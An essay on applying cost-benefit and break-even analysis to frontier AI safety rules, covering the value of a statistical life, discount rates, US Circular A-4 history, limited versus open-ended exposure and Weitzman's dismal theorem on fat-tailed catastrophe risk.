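# Which Frontier AI Safety Policy Questions Cost-Benefit Analysis Can Settle

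## What a cost-benefit estimate of an AI safety rule contains

Cost-benefit analysis evaluates a public policy by expressing its gains and losses in one unit, usually money, and comparing the totals. In the United States, the White House has required it for most economically significant regulations since the early 1980s, according to Leiserson in *Reforming regulation*. Agencies learned to use the method on subjects such as car safety and air quality, where accidents and illnesses are common enough to count. It is less clear whether it can also guide them on frontier AI.

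Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. These abilities could also help criminals, and some researchers fear that a capable enough system could escape its developers' control.

Governments could require disclosure, so that developers report safety incidents and publish test results, or audits, in which outside inspectors check those results. They could make developers liable in court for damage their models do. They could also require misuse safeguards to stop people from using a model to, say, build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They could fund public safety research into understanding and controlling the models. The most far-reaching option is to slow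 or pause the development of more capable ones. A cost-benefit estimate has the same parts for all of these policies, although most parties accept limits on the largest plausible gain and loss for some of them and nobody agrees on a limit for others.

### The parts of an estimate

An analyst starts with a baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule, and counts only the costs and benefits that the rule would add. If most developers already publish their safety tests, a law requiring them to do so gains little from those developers and costs them little. Its effect comes from the companies that would not have published, or would have stopped later. For frontier AI, the forecast also has to cover models that nobody has built yet, because newer models will replace today's most advanced ones.

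Taking one year at a time, the calculation is:

Net benefit = (cut in probability × loss) + ordinary harm avoided − cost

Costs include staff, tests, paperwork and the value lost when useful products reach people late or never. The estimate leaves out payments from one party to another, because one side's gain cancels the other's loss. Leiserson objects to this convention for tax rules. In 2024 the US Treasury announced a set of measures against a tax-avoidance strategy, which it expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. When the Trump administration moved to reverse one of them, the only economic effect listed in its analysis was a $163 million saving in compliance costs. Among AI policies, the convention matters most for liability. When a court orders a developer to pay a victim, the estimate includes the legal expense and the accidents that developers prevent because they fear having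 to pay, but not the payment itself.

Ordinary harm is familiar damage, such as fraud or a faulty medical answer, that happens often enough to leave records. A catastrophe is a loss on a national or global scale. It is existential if it would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), a working paper for the Institute for Law & AI, sets a higher threshold and reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people.

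To compare deaths with dollar costs, analysts use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. At that round figure, an event that kills 10,000 people is a loss of $100 billion and one that kills a million is a loss of $10 trillion, not counting damage to property or institutions.

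Scaling up the VSL is least reliable for the largest losses. People reveal a VSL through choices about small personal risks in a functioning society, and those choices do not show what they would pay to preserve the society itself. The legal scholar Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, points out that adding up the VSL of everyone alive would still understate the loss from human extinction, because extinction also removes every future life. Even for familiar harms, agencies do not always assign dollar values. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would stop putting dollar values on the health benefits of cleaner air while it considered other techniques. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that the agency did so because the old comparison conveyed more certainty than the evidence warranted. An agency that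 applied the same standard to AI catastrophes could hardly put a dollar value on them.

The cut in probability is the likelihood of the catastrophe under the baseline multiplied by the share of that likelihood the rule removes. If the baseline chance is 1 percent a year and a rule would prevent one case in ten, the cut is 0.1 percentage points a year. Small yearly risks accumulate. In Livermore's example, a one-in-a-million annual risk of an asteroid strike becomes a chance of about 5 percent over 50,000 years.

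Discounting converts future gains and losses into present values. At a rate r, the present value of a loss t years away is the loss divided by (1 + r) to the power t. The usual reason for discounting is that money in hand can earn a return. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, the US government's manual for regulatory analysis, set rates of 3 and 7 percent, according to the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*. The 2023 revision had a default rate of 1.7 percent in the draft and 2 percent in the final text, according to Febrizio, Hay and Xie's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. These rates give the following present values for a loss of $100 billion.

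| Years until the loss | At 2 percent | At 3 percent | At 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $82 billion | $74 billion | $51 billion |
| 30 | $55 billion | $41 billion | $13 billion |
| 100 | $14 billion | $5.2 billion | $0.12 billion |

The choice of discount rate changes the present value of the loss by a factor of 1.6 if the catastrophe is ten years away, and by a factor of about 120 if it is a century away. The long dispute over discount rates therefore matters little for an AI disaster expected within a decade, unless the loss includes the people who would have lived afterwards.

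Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, argue for a discount rate of zero where harm is irreversible, since nobody can invest a resource that no longer exists. They also praise the British Treasury for including in its discount rate an allowance for catastrophes that would wipe out all returns from a policy. Their praise is odd in one respect, because a larger allowance raises the rate and so shrinks the present value of protecting later generations. The allowance also treats the danger as fixed, when the purpose of an AI safety rule may be to reduce it.

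### Break-even analysis

Often the analyst has a fair idea of the cost and a rough idea of the loss, but no defensible figure for the cut in probability. Break-even analysis turns the formula round and solves for the missing number:

Break-even cut = (cost − ordinary harm avoided) ÷ loss

Suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and prevents no ordinary harm. If it guards against a $100 billion loss, it breaks even by cutting the annual probability of that loss by 0.5 percentage points, or one in 200. For a $10 trillion loss, the break-even cut is 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000. Phillips-Robins cites a "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction, from the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner. At that figure, the break-even cut is about one in 1.2 million.

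A rule cannot remove more risk than exists, so this one can pay for itself against the $100 billion loss only if the baseline probability of that loss is at least 0.5 percent a year. At exactly 0.5 percent, it would have to eliminate the risk entirely. Someone who puts the yearly chance at one in 1,000 can reject the rule on those terms without knowing anything about its design. But the rule needs to reduce that risk by less if it also prevents ordinary harm. If it prevents $400 million of fraud a year, the break-even reduction in the yearly probability of the $100 billion loss falls from 0.5 percentage points to 0.1. If it prevents $500 million, it pays for itself even with no reduction in catastrophic risk.

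The analyst has to choose the size of the loss, because the method cannot supply it. Raising the loss from $100 billion to $10 trillion lowered the break-even value by a factor of 100, and an advocate who is free to pick the scenario can bring that value down to almost any level. A break-even figure is informative only when it comes with a reason for the size of the loss and some evidence about whether the rule could reduce the risk by that much.

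### What US guidance asks for

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells agencies in Circular A-4 how to prepare the analysis that a 1993 executive order requires. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of OMB, reviews the results. According to the Congressional Research Service, OIRA's role in regulatory policy rests largely on executive orders and OMB guidance, not on statute. A new president can therefore change the rules of analysis without Congress, as two presidents have recently done.

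The 2003 text provides for break-even (or threshold) analysis when benefits that an agency cannot quantify are likely to be important. It does not explicitly address catastrophic risk, and Phillips-Robins proposed in 2022 that it should. The draft revision of April 2023 took a small step in that direction with a footnote encouraging analysts to consider whether a rule involving catastrophic risk might impose costs on future generations. It also suggested "real options" analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open, for rules about irreversible outcomes. Winter and colleagues welcomed the footnote but wanted a minimum time frame for every analysis and a clear statement that a very unlikely catastrophe still counts among the "important" and "likely" effects that agencies must assess. Their examples of possible irreversible acts included releasing an advanced model's weights, the trained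 numbers that make it work, because a developer cannot recall them once others hold copies.

In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 text of Circular A-4 with the final revision (OMB, 2023). Besides lowering the discount rate, the revision gave guidance on how to analyse the distribution of gains and losses between groups and when to count effects outside the United States (Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*). It applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, 2023). On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, Federal Register, 2025). OMB rescinded the revision that February.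 The 2003 version is back in effect (Center for Progressive Reform), so an agency that analysed an AI rule today would use guidance more than twenty years old. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the draft revision, supported an update, with caveats (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026).

The same order also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to name at least ten existing ones for repeal, and OMB limits the total cost that each agency may add. Benefits don't affect that limit. A $500 million AI rule that passed its break-even test by a wide margin would still need offsetting repeals, unless OMB exempted it or it fell under the order's exception for military, national security and similar functions.

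### Method and procedure

Phillips-Robins proposed the amendment to Circular A-4, a set of non-binding principles, and text for an executive order. The proposals differ in reach because the Circular covers only formal rulemaking by agencies, which leaves out most research funding and everything Congress does itself. Under the principles, agencies would keep a register of catastrophic risks in their field and would not dismiss a risk merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. Under the executive order, each relevant agency would send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the probability and size of these risks and proposals for reducing them.

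Phillips-Robins's amendment would keep cost-benefit analysis as the starting point, rather than the precautionary principle, the view that governments should act against extreme threats even when nobody can state their probability. One strict version of that principle picks the policy with the least bad worst case. He argues that this version would forbid a heart drug that would save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. It also gives no answer on pandemics, because every available policy leaves some chance of the worst case. He is unpersuaded by the objection that the probabilities are unknowable, because a policymaker has to choose something, even if only to do nothing, and any choice assumes something about the probabilities.

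Break-even analysis shows what probability a decision implies. A regulator who turns down the $500 million rule against a $10 trillion loss is acting as if the rule would cut the yearly probability of that loss by less than one in 20,000. The regulator may not have good grounds for thinking so. The analysis proves that officials cannot avoid implying a probability, but not that they can find a reliable one. Phillips-Robins accepts much of this. When a result depends on a tiny, uncertain probability of an enormous loss, he would have agencies treat the figure as an indication of direction and make a separate qualitative case.

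Livermore thinks the main problem is that OIRA reviews a rule only after an agency has decided to write one, so cost-benefit analysis can restrain action but is never used to test a decision to leave a risk alone. This does limited damage in car safety because an established agency with a clear mandate keeps proposing rules. For advanced AI, he saw no lead agency and found authority so unclear that it was hard to name a default one. Moreover, most of the people at risk live abroad or are not yet born, so they cannot vote in US elections.

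Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, which the president would order and OIRA would run with an interagency group and at least one round of public comment. Reviewers would look for measures with high net benefits, whether regulations, research subsidies or new laws. They would first work through the backlog of neglected risks, then repeat the review periodically. OIRA has done similar work before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" urging action, one of which helped bring about trans fat labels on food. Under Barack Obama, it coordinated a review of existing rules that identified several hundred reforms. Livermore admits that neither effort produced overwhelming results, and warns that OIRA has too few staff to take on the new review without more money.

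This account explains convincingly why nobody has been asked to produce an estimate for AI, but it shows less convincingly that method is secondary. Livermore asserts that existing methods would already justify steps against catastrophic risks, including advanced AI, that policymakers are passing up. But he works through no example for AI, and a review would still need an estimate of how much a rule reduces the probability of catastrophe. Reviewers also had no precedent to copy when both papers appeared in September 2022. Phillips-Robins reported that no public regulatory assessment had tried to value the regulation of AI systems that turn against human interests.

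## Limited and open-ended exposure, and the tests that tell them apart

To value such a regulation, an agency would need to know how much the regulation would change the danger from AI, not how large the total danger is. Exposure is the range of gains and losses that depends on which policy option a government chooses, so it excludes anything that would happen under every option.

Suppose a law requiring developers to report safety incidents lowers the yearly probability of a catastrophe from p to p − d. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the law reduces the expected yearly loss by dL, regardless of p. If the law does nothing to prevent catastrophes, d is zero, and people who put p at one in 1,000 and at one in five can agree on all of the law's costs and benefits. A cheap reporting rule for a dangerous technology therefore has a limited cost, even if the technology's risk has no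 upper limit. The baseline probability does matter when a rule removes a share of the risk, because d then depends on p.

Exposure is limited if most parties accept the grounds for a bound on the largest plausible gain and loss. It is open-ended if they agree on no such bound, so that extreme outcomes can dominate the expected value. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) draws a similar line between "limited-exposure" and "unlimited-exposure" situations, and puts climate change on the unlimited side. Weitzman argues that an analyst who leaves out the most extreme outcomes in a limited situation can still come close to the right answer. An analyst has no such assurance in an unlimited situation with a fat tail, where probability falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme.

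Weitzman classified whole problems, but governments choose between individual policies. Although the damage from climate change may have no upper limit, a rule requiring power stations to report their emissions costs only the monitoring and paperwork.

### Four combinations of cost and benefit

A policy's costs can be limited when its benefits are not, and the reverse, so each side needs its own classification.

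| | Limited cost | Open-ended cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited benefit | Reports of fraud and faulty medical advice | None of the main proposals |
| Open-ended benefit | Safeguards against biological weapons | A long pause in frontier development |

A duty to report fraud and faulty medical advice has limited costs and benefits. It takes staff time, and it can prevent at most the harm that fraud and bad advice cause. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) treats AI risk as a series of recurring accidents, like those in other complex technologies. He measures a country's net benefit as its gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, and argues that countries that prepare for accidents could outperform the winners of the initial race. This approach suits losses that a country can survive and learn from,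 but not a loss it could not survive.

Safeguards that stop a model from helping to build a biological weapon cost money to develop and run, and they sometimes block legitimate researchers. Developers can measure both drawbacks. The benefit may include averting a pandemic, and there is no agreed estimate of how bad the worst engineered pandemic could be. A government that does without the safeguards therefore exposes itself to an open-ended loss.

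*Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals, argues from this combination that if governments accept that AI systems powerful enough to transform society may arrive fairly soon, then virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds of a good outcome "will be cost-justified". Its first recommendations include reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, which it expects to create no significant barriers to innovation. The argument works for those measures because their costs are limited, but it doesn't extend to every measure that would improve the odds, since some have costs with no agreed ceiling.

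A long pause, for example, might prevent an existential catastrophe, but it might also forgo decades of growth and medical progress. A one-month pause, by contrast, delays products by about a month, and most parties could accept an upper bound on the loss from that delay.

The remaining combination is an open-ended cost with a limited benefit. A permanent ban on more capable models, imposed only to reduce fraud, would be an example. An analyst could reject such a ban without a detailed estimate if its lowest plausible cost exceeded the harm from all the fraud it could prevent.

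### The five tests

Five questions help to sort the costs and benefits of a policy.

1. Do most parties accept a ceiling on the loss?
2. Does the probability of the loss rest on a record or an experiment?
3. Does anyone know how much the rule changes the harm?
4. Can people correct a mistake in time?
5. Does the net benefit keep the same sign over all defensible inputs?

The question about a ceiling comes from Weitzman, who thought a climate catastrophe possible in principle because researchers did not know enough to bound the damage narrowly. Fraud against bank customers has a ceiling, since thieves cannot take more than the accounts hold, and payment records show that actual losses are far smaller. The harm from an engineered pathogen has no comparable limit. An analyst can always finish the calculation by choosing a maximum loss, but a ceiling chosen for that reason does not pass the test.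 Weitzman chose one himself, using a number that works like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, and his results depended heavily on that number, in which he admitted having little confidence.

Weitzman also compared kinds of evidence about probability. Astronomers know a good deal about the orbits of asteroids and how often large ones have hit the Earth. From that record, he judged a giant impact in the next two centuries to be about 10,000 times less likely than 20°C of warming, to which he gave a very rough probability of 1 percent. For genetically modified crops, he relied on an understanding of the mechanism instead of a record of past disasters. He thought they were unlikely to devastate wild plants because countless mutations have already arisen in nature, and most of them failed to spread under natural selection.

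Banks and courts can count AI-enabled frauds, and researchers can run experiments that compare people attempting a task with and without a model. The evidence on a loss of human control is much weaker. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent if development continues at full speed. The paper presents its results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgments, not as estimated probabilities. A figure of that kind does not pass the test, though whether anyone can produce a better one is disputed.

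A regulator can know how likely a harm is without knowing how much a rule would reduce it. Weitzman wanted to know the total cost of any programme against a catastrophe and how much of the extreme risk it would remove. Governments can estimate the reduction for frequent harms by introducing a rule in one place before another and comparing the results, but they cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened. Developers can usefully test whether a safeguard makes a model refuse dangerous requests, but the test covers only one step on the way to an attack. The attacker may use another model, or fail later for lack of materials.

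Whether people can correct a mistake in time depends on whether they notice and respond faster than the damage spreads. Climate change develops slowly, which gives governments more time to learn than a biological disaster would. Weitzman pointed out that this advantage is partly illusory, because the climate takes centuries to respond fully to greenhouse gases, so the world commits itself to warming before it sees the result. He also noted that spending on clean energy can be irreversible, and might turn out to be more than was necessary.

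Gan treats the danger from AI as an "absorbing" loss of human control, a state the world cannot leave once it enters. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), uses a similar idea. It covers only outcomes whose catastrophic effects would be immediate or impossible to prevent by any feasible remedy. At the other extreme, an agency can change a badly designed reporting form the following year.

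To answer the fifth question, an analyst varies every uncertain input over all the values that an informed person could defend and checks whether the net benefit crosses zero. If it never does, the sign is robust, even though the size of the net benefit may still be unknown. This test has no single source. It extends break-even analysis from one unknown number to several. Its weakness is that an analyst can make almost any conclusion robust by dismissing inconvenient values as indefensible. A fair range excludes only values that conflict with the evidence.

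The answers to questions 1 to 4 usually predict the answer to question 5, because they show how wide the ranges are for the size of the loss, its probability, the rule's effect and how long a mistake would last. If all four ranges are narrow, the range for the net benefit is narrow too and less likely to span zero. But a rule with a known cost of $50 million and a benefit between $40 million and $60 million could have a positive or negative net benefit, although a wrong decision would cost at most $10 million. And a policy with very uncertain benefits still has a positive net benefit if every plausible benefit is larger than the cost. The analyst therefore has to apply the questions to costs and benefits separately. No official standard combines the five questions.

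### How the ceiling depends on who counts

Multiplying a population by the value of a statistical life (VSL) counts only the deaths of people now alive, so the result is not a firm ceiling on the worst loss. The US government generally uses a VSL of $10 million for health, safety and environmental rules, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). For 340 million Americans, that comes to $3.4 quadrillion, or more than a century of national output at its present level.

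Changes in the VSL move this ceiling modestly. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a value of $14.2 million in 2025 prices, which raises the total to $4.8 quadrillion. In 2023, the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed valuing children's lives at twice the adult VSL. This would add about $0.7 quadrillion, since the United States has roughly 73 million children. W. Kip Viscusi, a longtime VSL scholar at Vanderbilt, wrote in a comment cited in the Federal Register (2026) that he saw "no sound rationale" for the proposal.

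The choice of population makes a much larger difference.

| Who counts | Ceiling on the loss | Value of cutting the probability by one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans, at $10 million each | $3.4 quadrillion | $340 billion |
| 340 million Americans, at $14.2 million each | $4.8 quadrillion | $483 billion |
| 8 billion people, at $10 million each | $80 quadrillion | $8 trillion |
| Everyone alive and all future generations | None agreed | None agreed |

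The worldwide figure applies an American VSL to people who are mostly much poorer and would pay less to reduce their own risks. Using lower values for them would reduce the ceiling, but it would also treat a death in Lagos as a smaller loss than a death in Boston. Economics cannot settle whether to do that, and the official answer has changed with the administration. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4, now withdrawn, counted the global effects of climate change as benefits. In *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, Shapiro thought this change would increase support for regulation.

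Counting future generations may remove the upper limit on exposure, since nobody knows how many people will live if humanity survives. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to basing government policy on that number. They conclude that democratic governments cannot use the argument from future people as a guide, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They add that governments do not need the argument, since standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

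Their approach gives the calculation a very high ceiling. At a $10 million VSL, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the average American produces in a year, and $34 trillion to the whole country. The economist Charles Jones said in an interview with Stanford GSB that even a 1 percent risk from AI justifies economically large action. That may well be right, but a ceiling of $3.4 quadrillion does little to narrow an estimate when the change in probability is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Estimates of the ceiling also differ. Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction, $600 trillion, is less than a fifth of what the VSL method gives for Americans alone.

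### Sign and size in a worked example

Suppose an incident-reporting rule costs between $20 million and $60 million a year and prevents between 25 and 50 percent of ordinary harms worth between $300 million and $2 billion a year. Its annual benefit is then at least $75 million (25 percent of $300 million) and at most $1 billion (50 percent of $2 billion). Subtracting the highest cost from the lowest benefit leaves $15 million, and subtracting the lowest cost from the highest benefit leaves $980 million. The rule is therefore worth having anywhere in these ranges, even though the size of its net benefit is uncertain by a factor of about 65.

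Now suppose the reports may also help developers prevent a catastrophe, cutting its yearly probability by between zero and one in 10,000. With the $3.4 quadrillion ceiling, this adds between zero and $340 billion a year. The lowest net benefit is still $15 million, but the highest is now about $341 billion, and if future generations are counted there may be no upper limit. The size of the net benefit is therefore unknown for practical purposes, but it is still positive because the new term can only add to it.

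Finally, suppose legislators amend the rule so that officials may hold back a new model until they have studied the reports on earlier ones. The delays could reduce economic growth, costing anywhere from zero to $300 billion a year (about 1 percent of US output).

| What the estimate includes | Lowest net benefit per year | Highest net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs and ordinary harms | $15 million | $980 million |
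| The same, with a possible cut in catastrophe probability | $15 million | $341 billion |
| The same, with a possible loss of growth | −$300 billion | $341 billion |

Whether the amended rule's net benefit is positive or negative now depends on the assumptions. Suppose the loss of growth is $300 billion. If only Americans count, the rule has to cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by about one in 11,000 to break even, which is close to the top of the assumed range. If all 8 billion people count at the same VSL, a cut of about one in 270,000 is enough. At Posner's $600 trillion valuation, the cut would have to be one in 2,000, five times the largest that the example allows. Officials who agree on every fact about the rule could still disagree about whether to adopt it because they count different people.

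The result stopped being robust because of the power to delay models, not the reporting duty. Legislators could pass the reporting duty based on its own estimate and debate the delays separately. Analyzing the whole package together would hide this, because it would give one very uncertain total for both provisions when only one is controversial.

If a rule's net benefits are robustly positive, it is better than no rule, but not necessarily better than another rule that also passes that test. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to offset each new cost with savings, so an agency will want to know which of its proposals gains the most per dollar, which depends on the size of the net benefits.

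Gan's model has a result with the same structure. He uses it to compare taking computing power for more safety research from a developer's customers with taking it from the developer's work on more capable models. One of his policies takes it from customers and does most of the safety work early. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent in one scenario and from 25 to 14 percent in another. The benefit is more than twice as large in the first scenario, but the threshold for choosing between the two sources is the same in both, so his answer is robust to the probability of catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

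The threshold depends on how much service customers can be asked to lose, and the answer can change with the share of computing power that goes to research. In the baseline, customers should give up service if they can use the computing power that research frees once development is complete. The answer reverses when research takes more than 64 percent of the total. According to one developer's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. This uncertainty is more useful than the uncertainty about catastrophe because an auditor could resolve it.

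### Whether any exposure is limited

Every policy has some chance, however remote, of contributing to a catastrophe. An incident report could show a terrorist which requests got past a model's safeguards. Paperwork could delay a careful developer long enough for a reckless one to overtake it. If effects like these count, a critic can argue that no exposure is limited, so the classification doesn't distinguish between policies.

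A tiny effect is enough for the objection to hold. In the first version of the example, the reporting rule's lowest net benefit was $15 million a year. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of $3.4 quadrillion, the rule would wipe out that benefit by raising the yearly probability of catastrophe by one in 227 million. No experiment could detect or rule out such a small change.

One reply is to ignore any probability below some threshold. Weitzman considered such thresholds arbitrary and rejected setting a probability to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise. A threshold would also be a problem for anyone who supports rules against catastrophes, since it could exclude the benefits of those rules along with the unlikely side effects of reporting.

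A better reply is to require a causal pathway. The safety framework that includes a question about remedies also requires an identifiable pathway to the catastrophic outcome and at least one threat scenario that the developer can simulate. It counts only outcomes that are "net new", meaning that nobody could already cause them with existing tools. This applies the idea of exposure to a model instead of a law.

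When a rule has no known pathway to an effect on risk, there is no more reason to think it raises the risk than lowers it. Unspecified consequences of an incident report might help a terrorist, or equally the police. An analyst can leave such consequences out, however likely they are, because nothing indicates their direction. An effect with a small probability but a clear mechanism stays in the estimate.

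Both of the critic's examples have pathways, so the analyst has to examine them. A public report that described how to defeat a safeguard would be dangerous, and legislators can address this by keeping the technical details confidential. The delay to a careful developer is much less plausible when the rule costs the whole industry at most $60 million a year and the leading companies spend billions on computing. It becomes plausible once officials can hold back a model for months, which is another reason to assess that power separately.

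Weitzman faced a related objection, that his reasoning about climate change would also apply to half a dozen other dangers, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He replied that a danger is no less serious because others resemble it, and he compared climate change with asteroids and genetically modified crops, looking at the mechanism and record of each, to show that the cases differ. He found climate change more worrying than anything else on the list, but called this little more than raw intuition. His method holds up better than his ranking, which rested on comparisons with only two of the other dangers, neither of them runaway computer systems.

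Requiring a pathway can leave real harms out, because people may lack the imagination to find one and a developer that writes its own framework also chooses where to look. A finding that exposure is limited therefore rests on present knowledge, and an agency should revise it when someone describes a new way for the rule to do harm. Advocates of a rule also need to describe a pathway for its benefits. Anyone who claims that incident reports cut the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000 needs to explain how, for instance by showing that a report of a near miss would lead other developers to find the same fault in their own models. Without such an explanation, the analysis should count the catastrophe benefit as zero, and the reporting rule has to pass the cost-benefit test based only on the fraud and accidents it prevents.

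## Why estimates become unstable when losses have no ceiling

An advocate who has described a pathway to a catastrophe still has to say how large the loss could be, and sometimes that choice decides the result. Suppose every serious AI incident causes at least $1 billion of damage, and the chance that the damage exceeds x is:

Chance of a loss above x = ($1 billion ÷ x)^a

The exponent a controls how fast large losses become rare. When the loss grows tenfold, its chance falls by a factor of 100 if a is 2, 10 if a is 1, and about 3 if a is 0.5. An analyst calculates the average loss per incident by choosing a cap and counting every larger loss as equal to the cap.

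| Exponent a | Average loss, cap of $100 billion | Average loss, cap of $10 trillion | Average loss, cap of $3.4 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 1 | $5.6 billion | $10.2 billion | $16.0 billion |
| 0.5 | $19 billion | $199 billion | $3.7 trillion |

The highest cap is the value of all American lives at $10 million each. If M is the cap in billions of dollars, the average loss for a = 2, also in billions, is 2 − 1/M, which never exceeds $2 billion. For a = 1 it is 1 + ln M, so each tenfold increase in the cap adds another $2.3 billion. For a = 0.5 it is 2√M − 1, so a cap 100 times higher makes the average about ten times larger. When a is 1 or below, the average grows without limit as the cap rises, so the choice of cap determines the estimate.

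Suppose a hypothetical rule costs $500 million a year and prevents 5 percent of incidents, whatever their size, in a world with one incident a year. If a is 2, the rule saves $100 million a year and fails under every cap. If a is 0.5, it saves at least $950 million a year and passes under every cap. If a is 1, the result depends on the analyst's arbitrary choice of cap. The rule saves $280 million a year and fails with a $100 billion cap, but saves $510 million and passes with a $10 trillion cap.

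A record of past incidents may not help. If a is 1, one loss in 100 exceeds $100 billion, so a record of 50 incidents has about a 60 percent chance of containing no loss that large. Yet such losses contribute $5.6 billion of the $10.2 billion average under the $10 trillion cap.

All three distributions in the table have fat tails by Weitzman's definition, because the probability falls more slowly than exponentially, so a fat tail alone is not enough to make an estimate unstable. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, draws a more useful distinction, based on how an answer changes as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events. If the answer hardly changes, the tail is irrelevant. Under "weak tail dominance", the rarer events matter but the answer converges. Under "strong tail dominance", the answer never converges. His example is a building code that keeps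 houses 100 metres from a geological fault, based on earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year. Under strong tail dominance, including rarer earthquakes would raise the distance to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, without ever reaching a best distance. An exponent of 1.2 in the example above would give weak tail dominance. The average loss rises from $4.0 billion to $5.2 billion between the two lower caps, but it never exceeds $6 billion, however high the cap.

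Probability curves with very different tails can fit the same evidence about ordinary outcomes. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011) compares two curves for the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Both give a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. The fat-tailed curve gives a 1.4 percent chance of at least 10°C, while the normal (bell-shaped) curve gives about one in 1.4 million.

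### The dismal theorem

Weitzman's "dismal theorem" of 2009 gives a reason to expect fat tails when people have to learn about a danger from limited evidence. His model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption after subtracting climate damage is 1 today and C in the future. Its growth is Y = ln C, and:

Y = μ + sZ

Here μ is average growth, Z is a random shock of standard size, and s is a parameter that scales the shock. In the climate application, s roughly corresponds to the planet's sensitivity to greenhouse gases.

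Because nobody knows s, the analyst starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about s before seeing data, which Weitzman makes proportional to s^(−k). A larger k makes high values of s less likely, but no value of k makes them impossible. The analyst then updates the prior using n observations, such as the findings of n studies, and averages over all possible values of s. This gives a new distribution for Y, whose extreme tail shrinks only as a power of Y, with exponent n + k, even if the tail would have been thin had the analyst known s. For example, when the shock is normal, averaging over the unknown s produces a Student-t distribution, which has a slightly lower peak and fatter tails than a normal curve.

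The remaining ingredient is the value of consumption to people who have very little. Weitzman makes the value of one extra unit proportional to C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. At η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99 percent of it. Total utility then falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. Because C equals e^Y, the value of an extra unit is e^(−ηY), which grows exponentially as Y falls. The price that people today would pay, per unit, for a little more guaranteed consumption in the future is:

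Price = β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy

The factor β discounts the future, and f(y) is the new distribution for growth. Towards the worst outcomes, f(y) shrinks like a power of y while e^(−ηy) grows exponentially. Their product therefore grows without limit, which makes the price infinite.

This result depends on several premises holding together. If the analyst knew s and the shock were normal, the tail would be thin and the price finite. Instead, the analyst has a prior that allows s to be arbitrarily high, and only finite data. More observations make the tail fall faster, but never exponentially. The fat tail makes the price infinite because the utility function puts no limit on the value of an extra unit of consumption. With such a limit, the price would be finite. It also matters that the fat tail is in the logarithm of consumption, because a power law there puts far more probability near zero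 consumption than a power law in consumption itself. The discount rate hardly matters, since multiplying an infinite quantity by any positive β leaves it infinite. For this reason, Weitzman thought economists were giving too much attention to discounting.

Weitzman did not think anyone should pay an infinite price, so he put a floor under consumption at the level where society dies. He derived the floor from λ, his value of a statistical life for civilisation, measured in multiples of yearly consumption. At η = 2, the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + λ), or about 1 percent of present consumption if λ is 100. He proved that for any k and any fixed amount of data, the price grows without limit as λ grows. If λ is held fixed, however, enough data would bring the estimate to its true value.

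One of his examples gives a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. With η = 2 and λ = 1,000, and ignoring discounting, people would give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. For a probability q, his utility function implies that they would pay the following share:

Share of consumption = qλ ÷ (1 + qλ)

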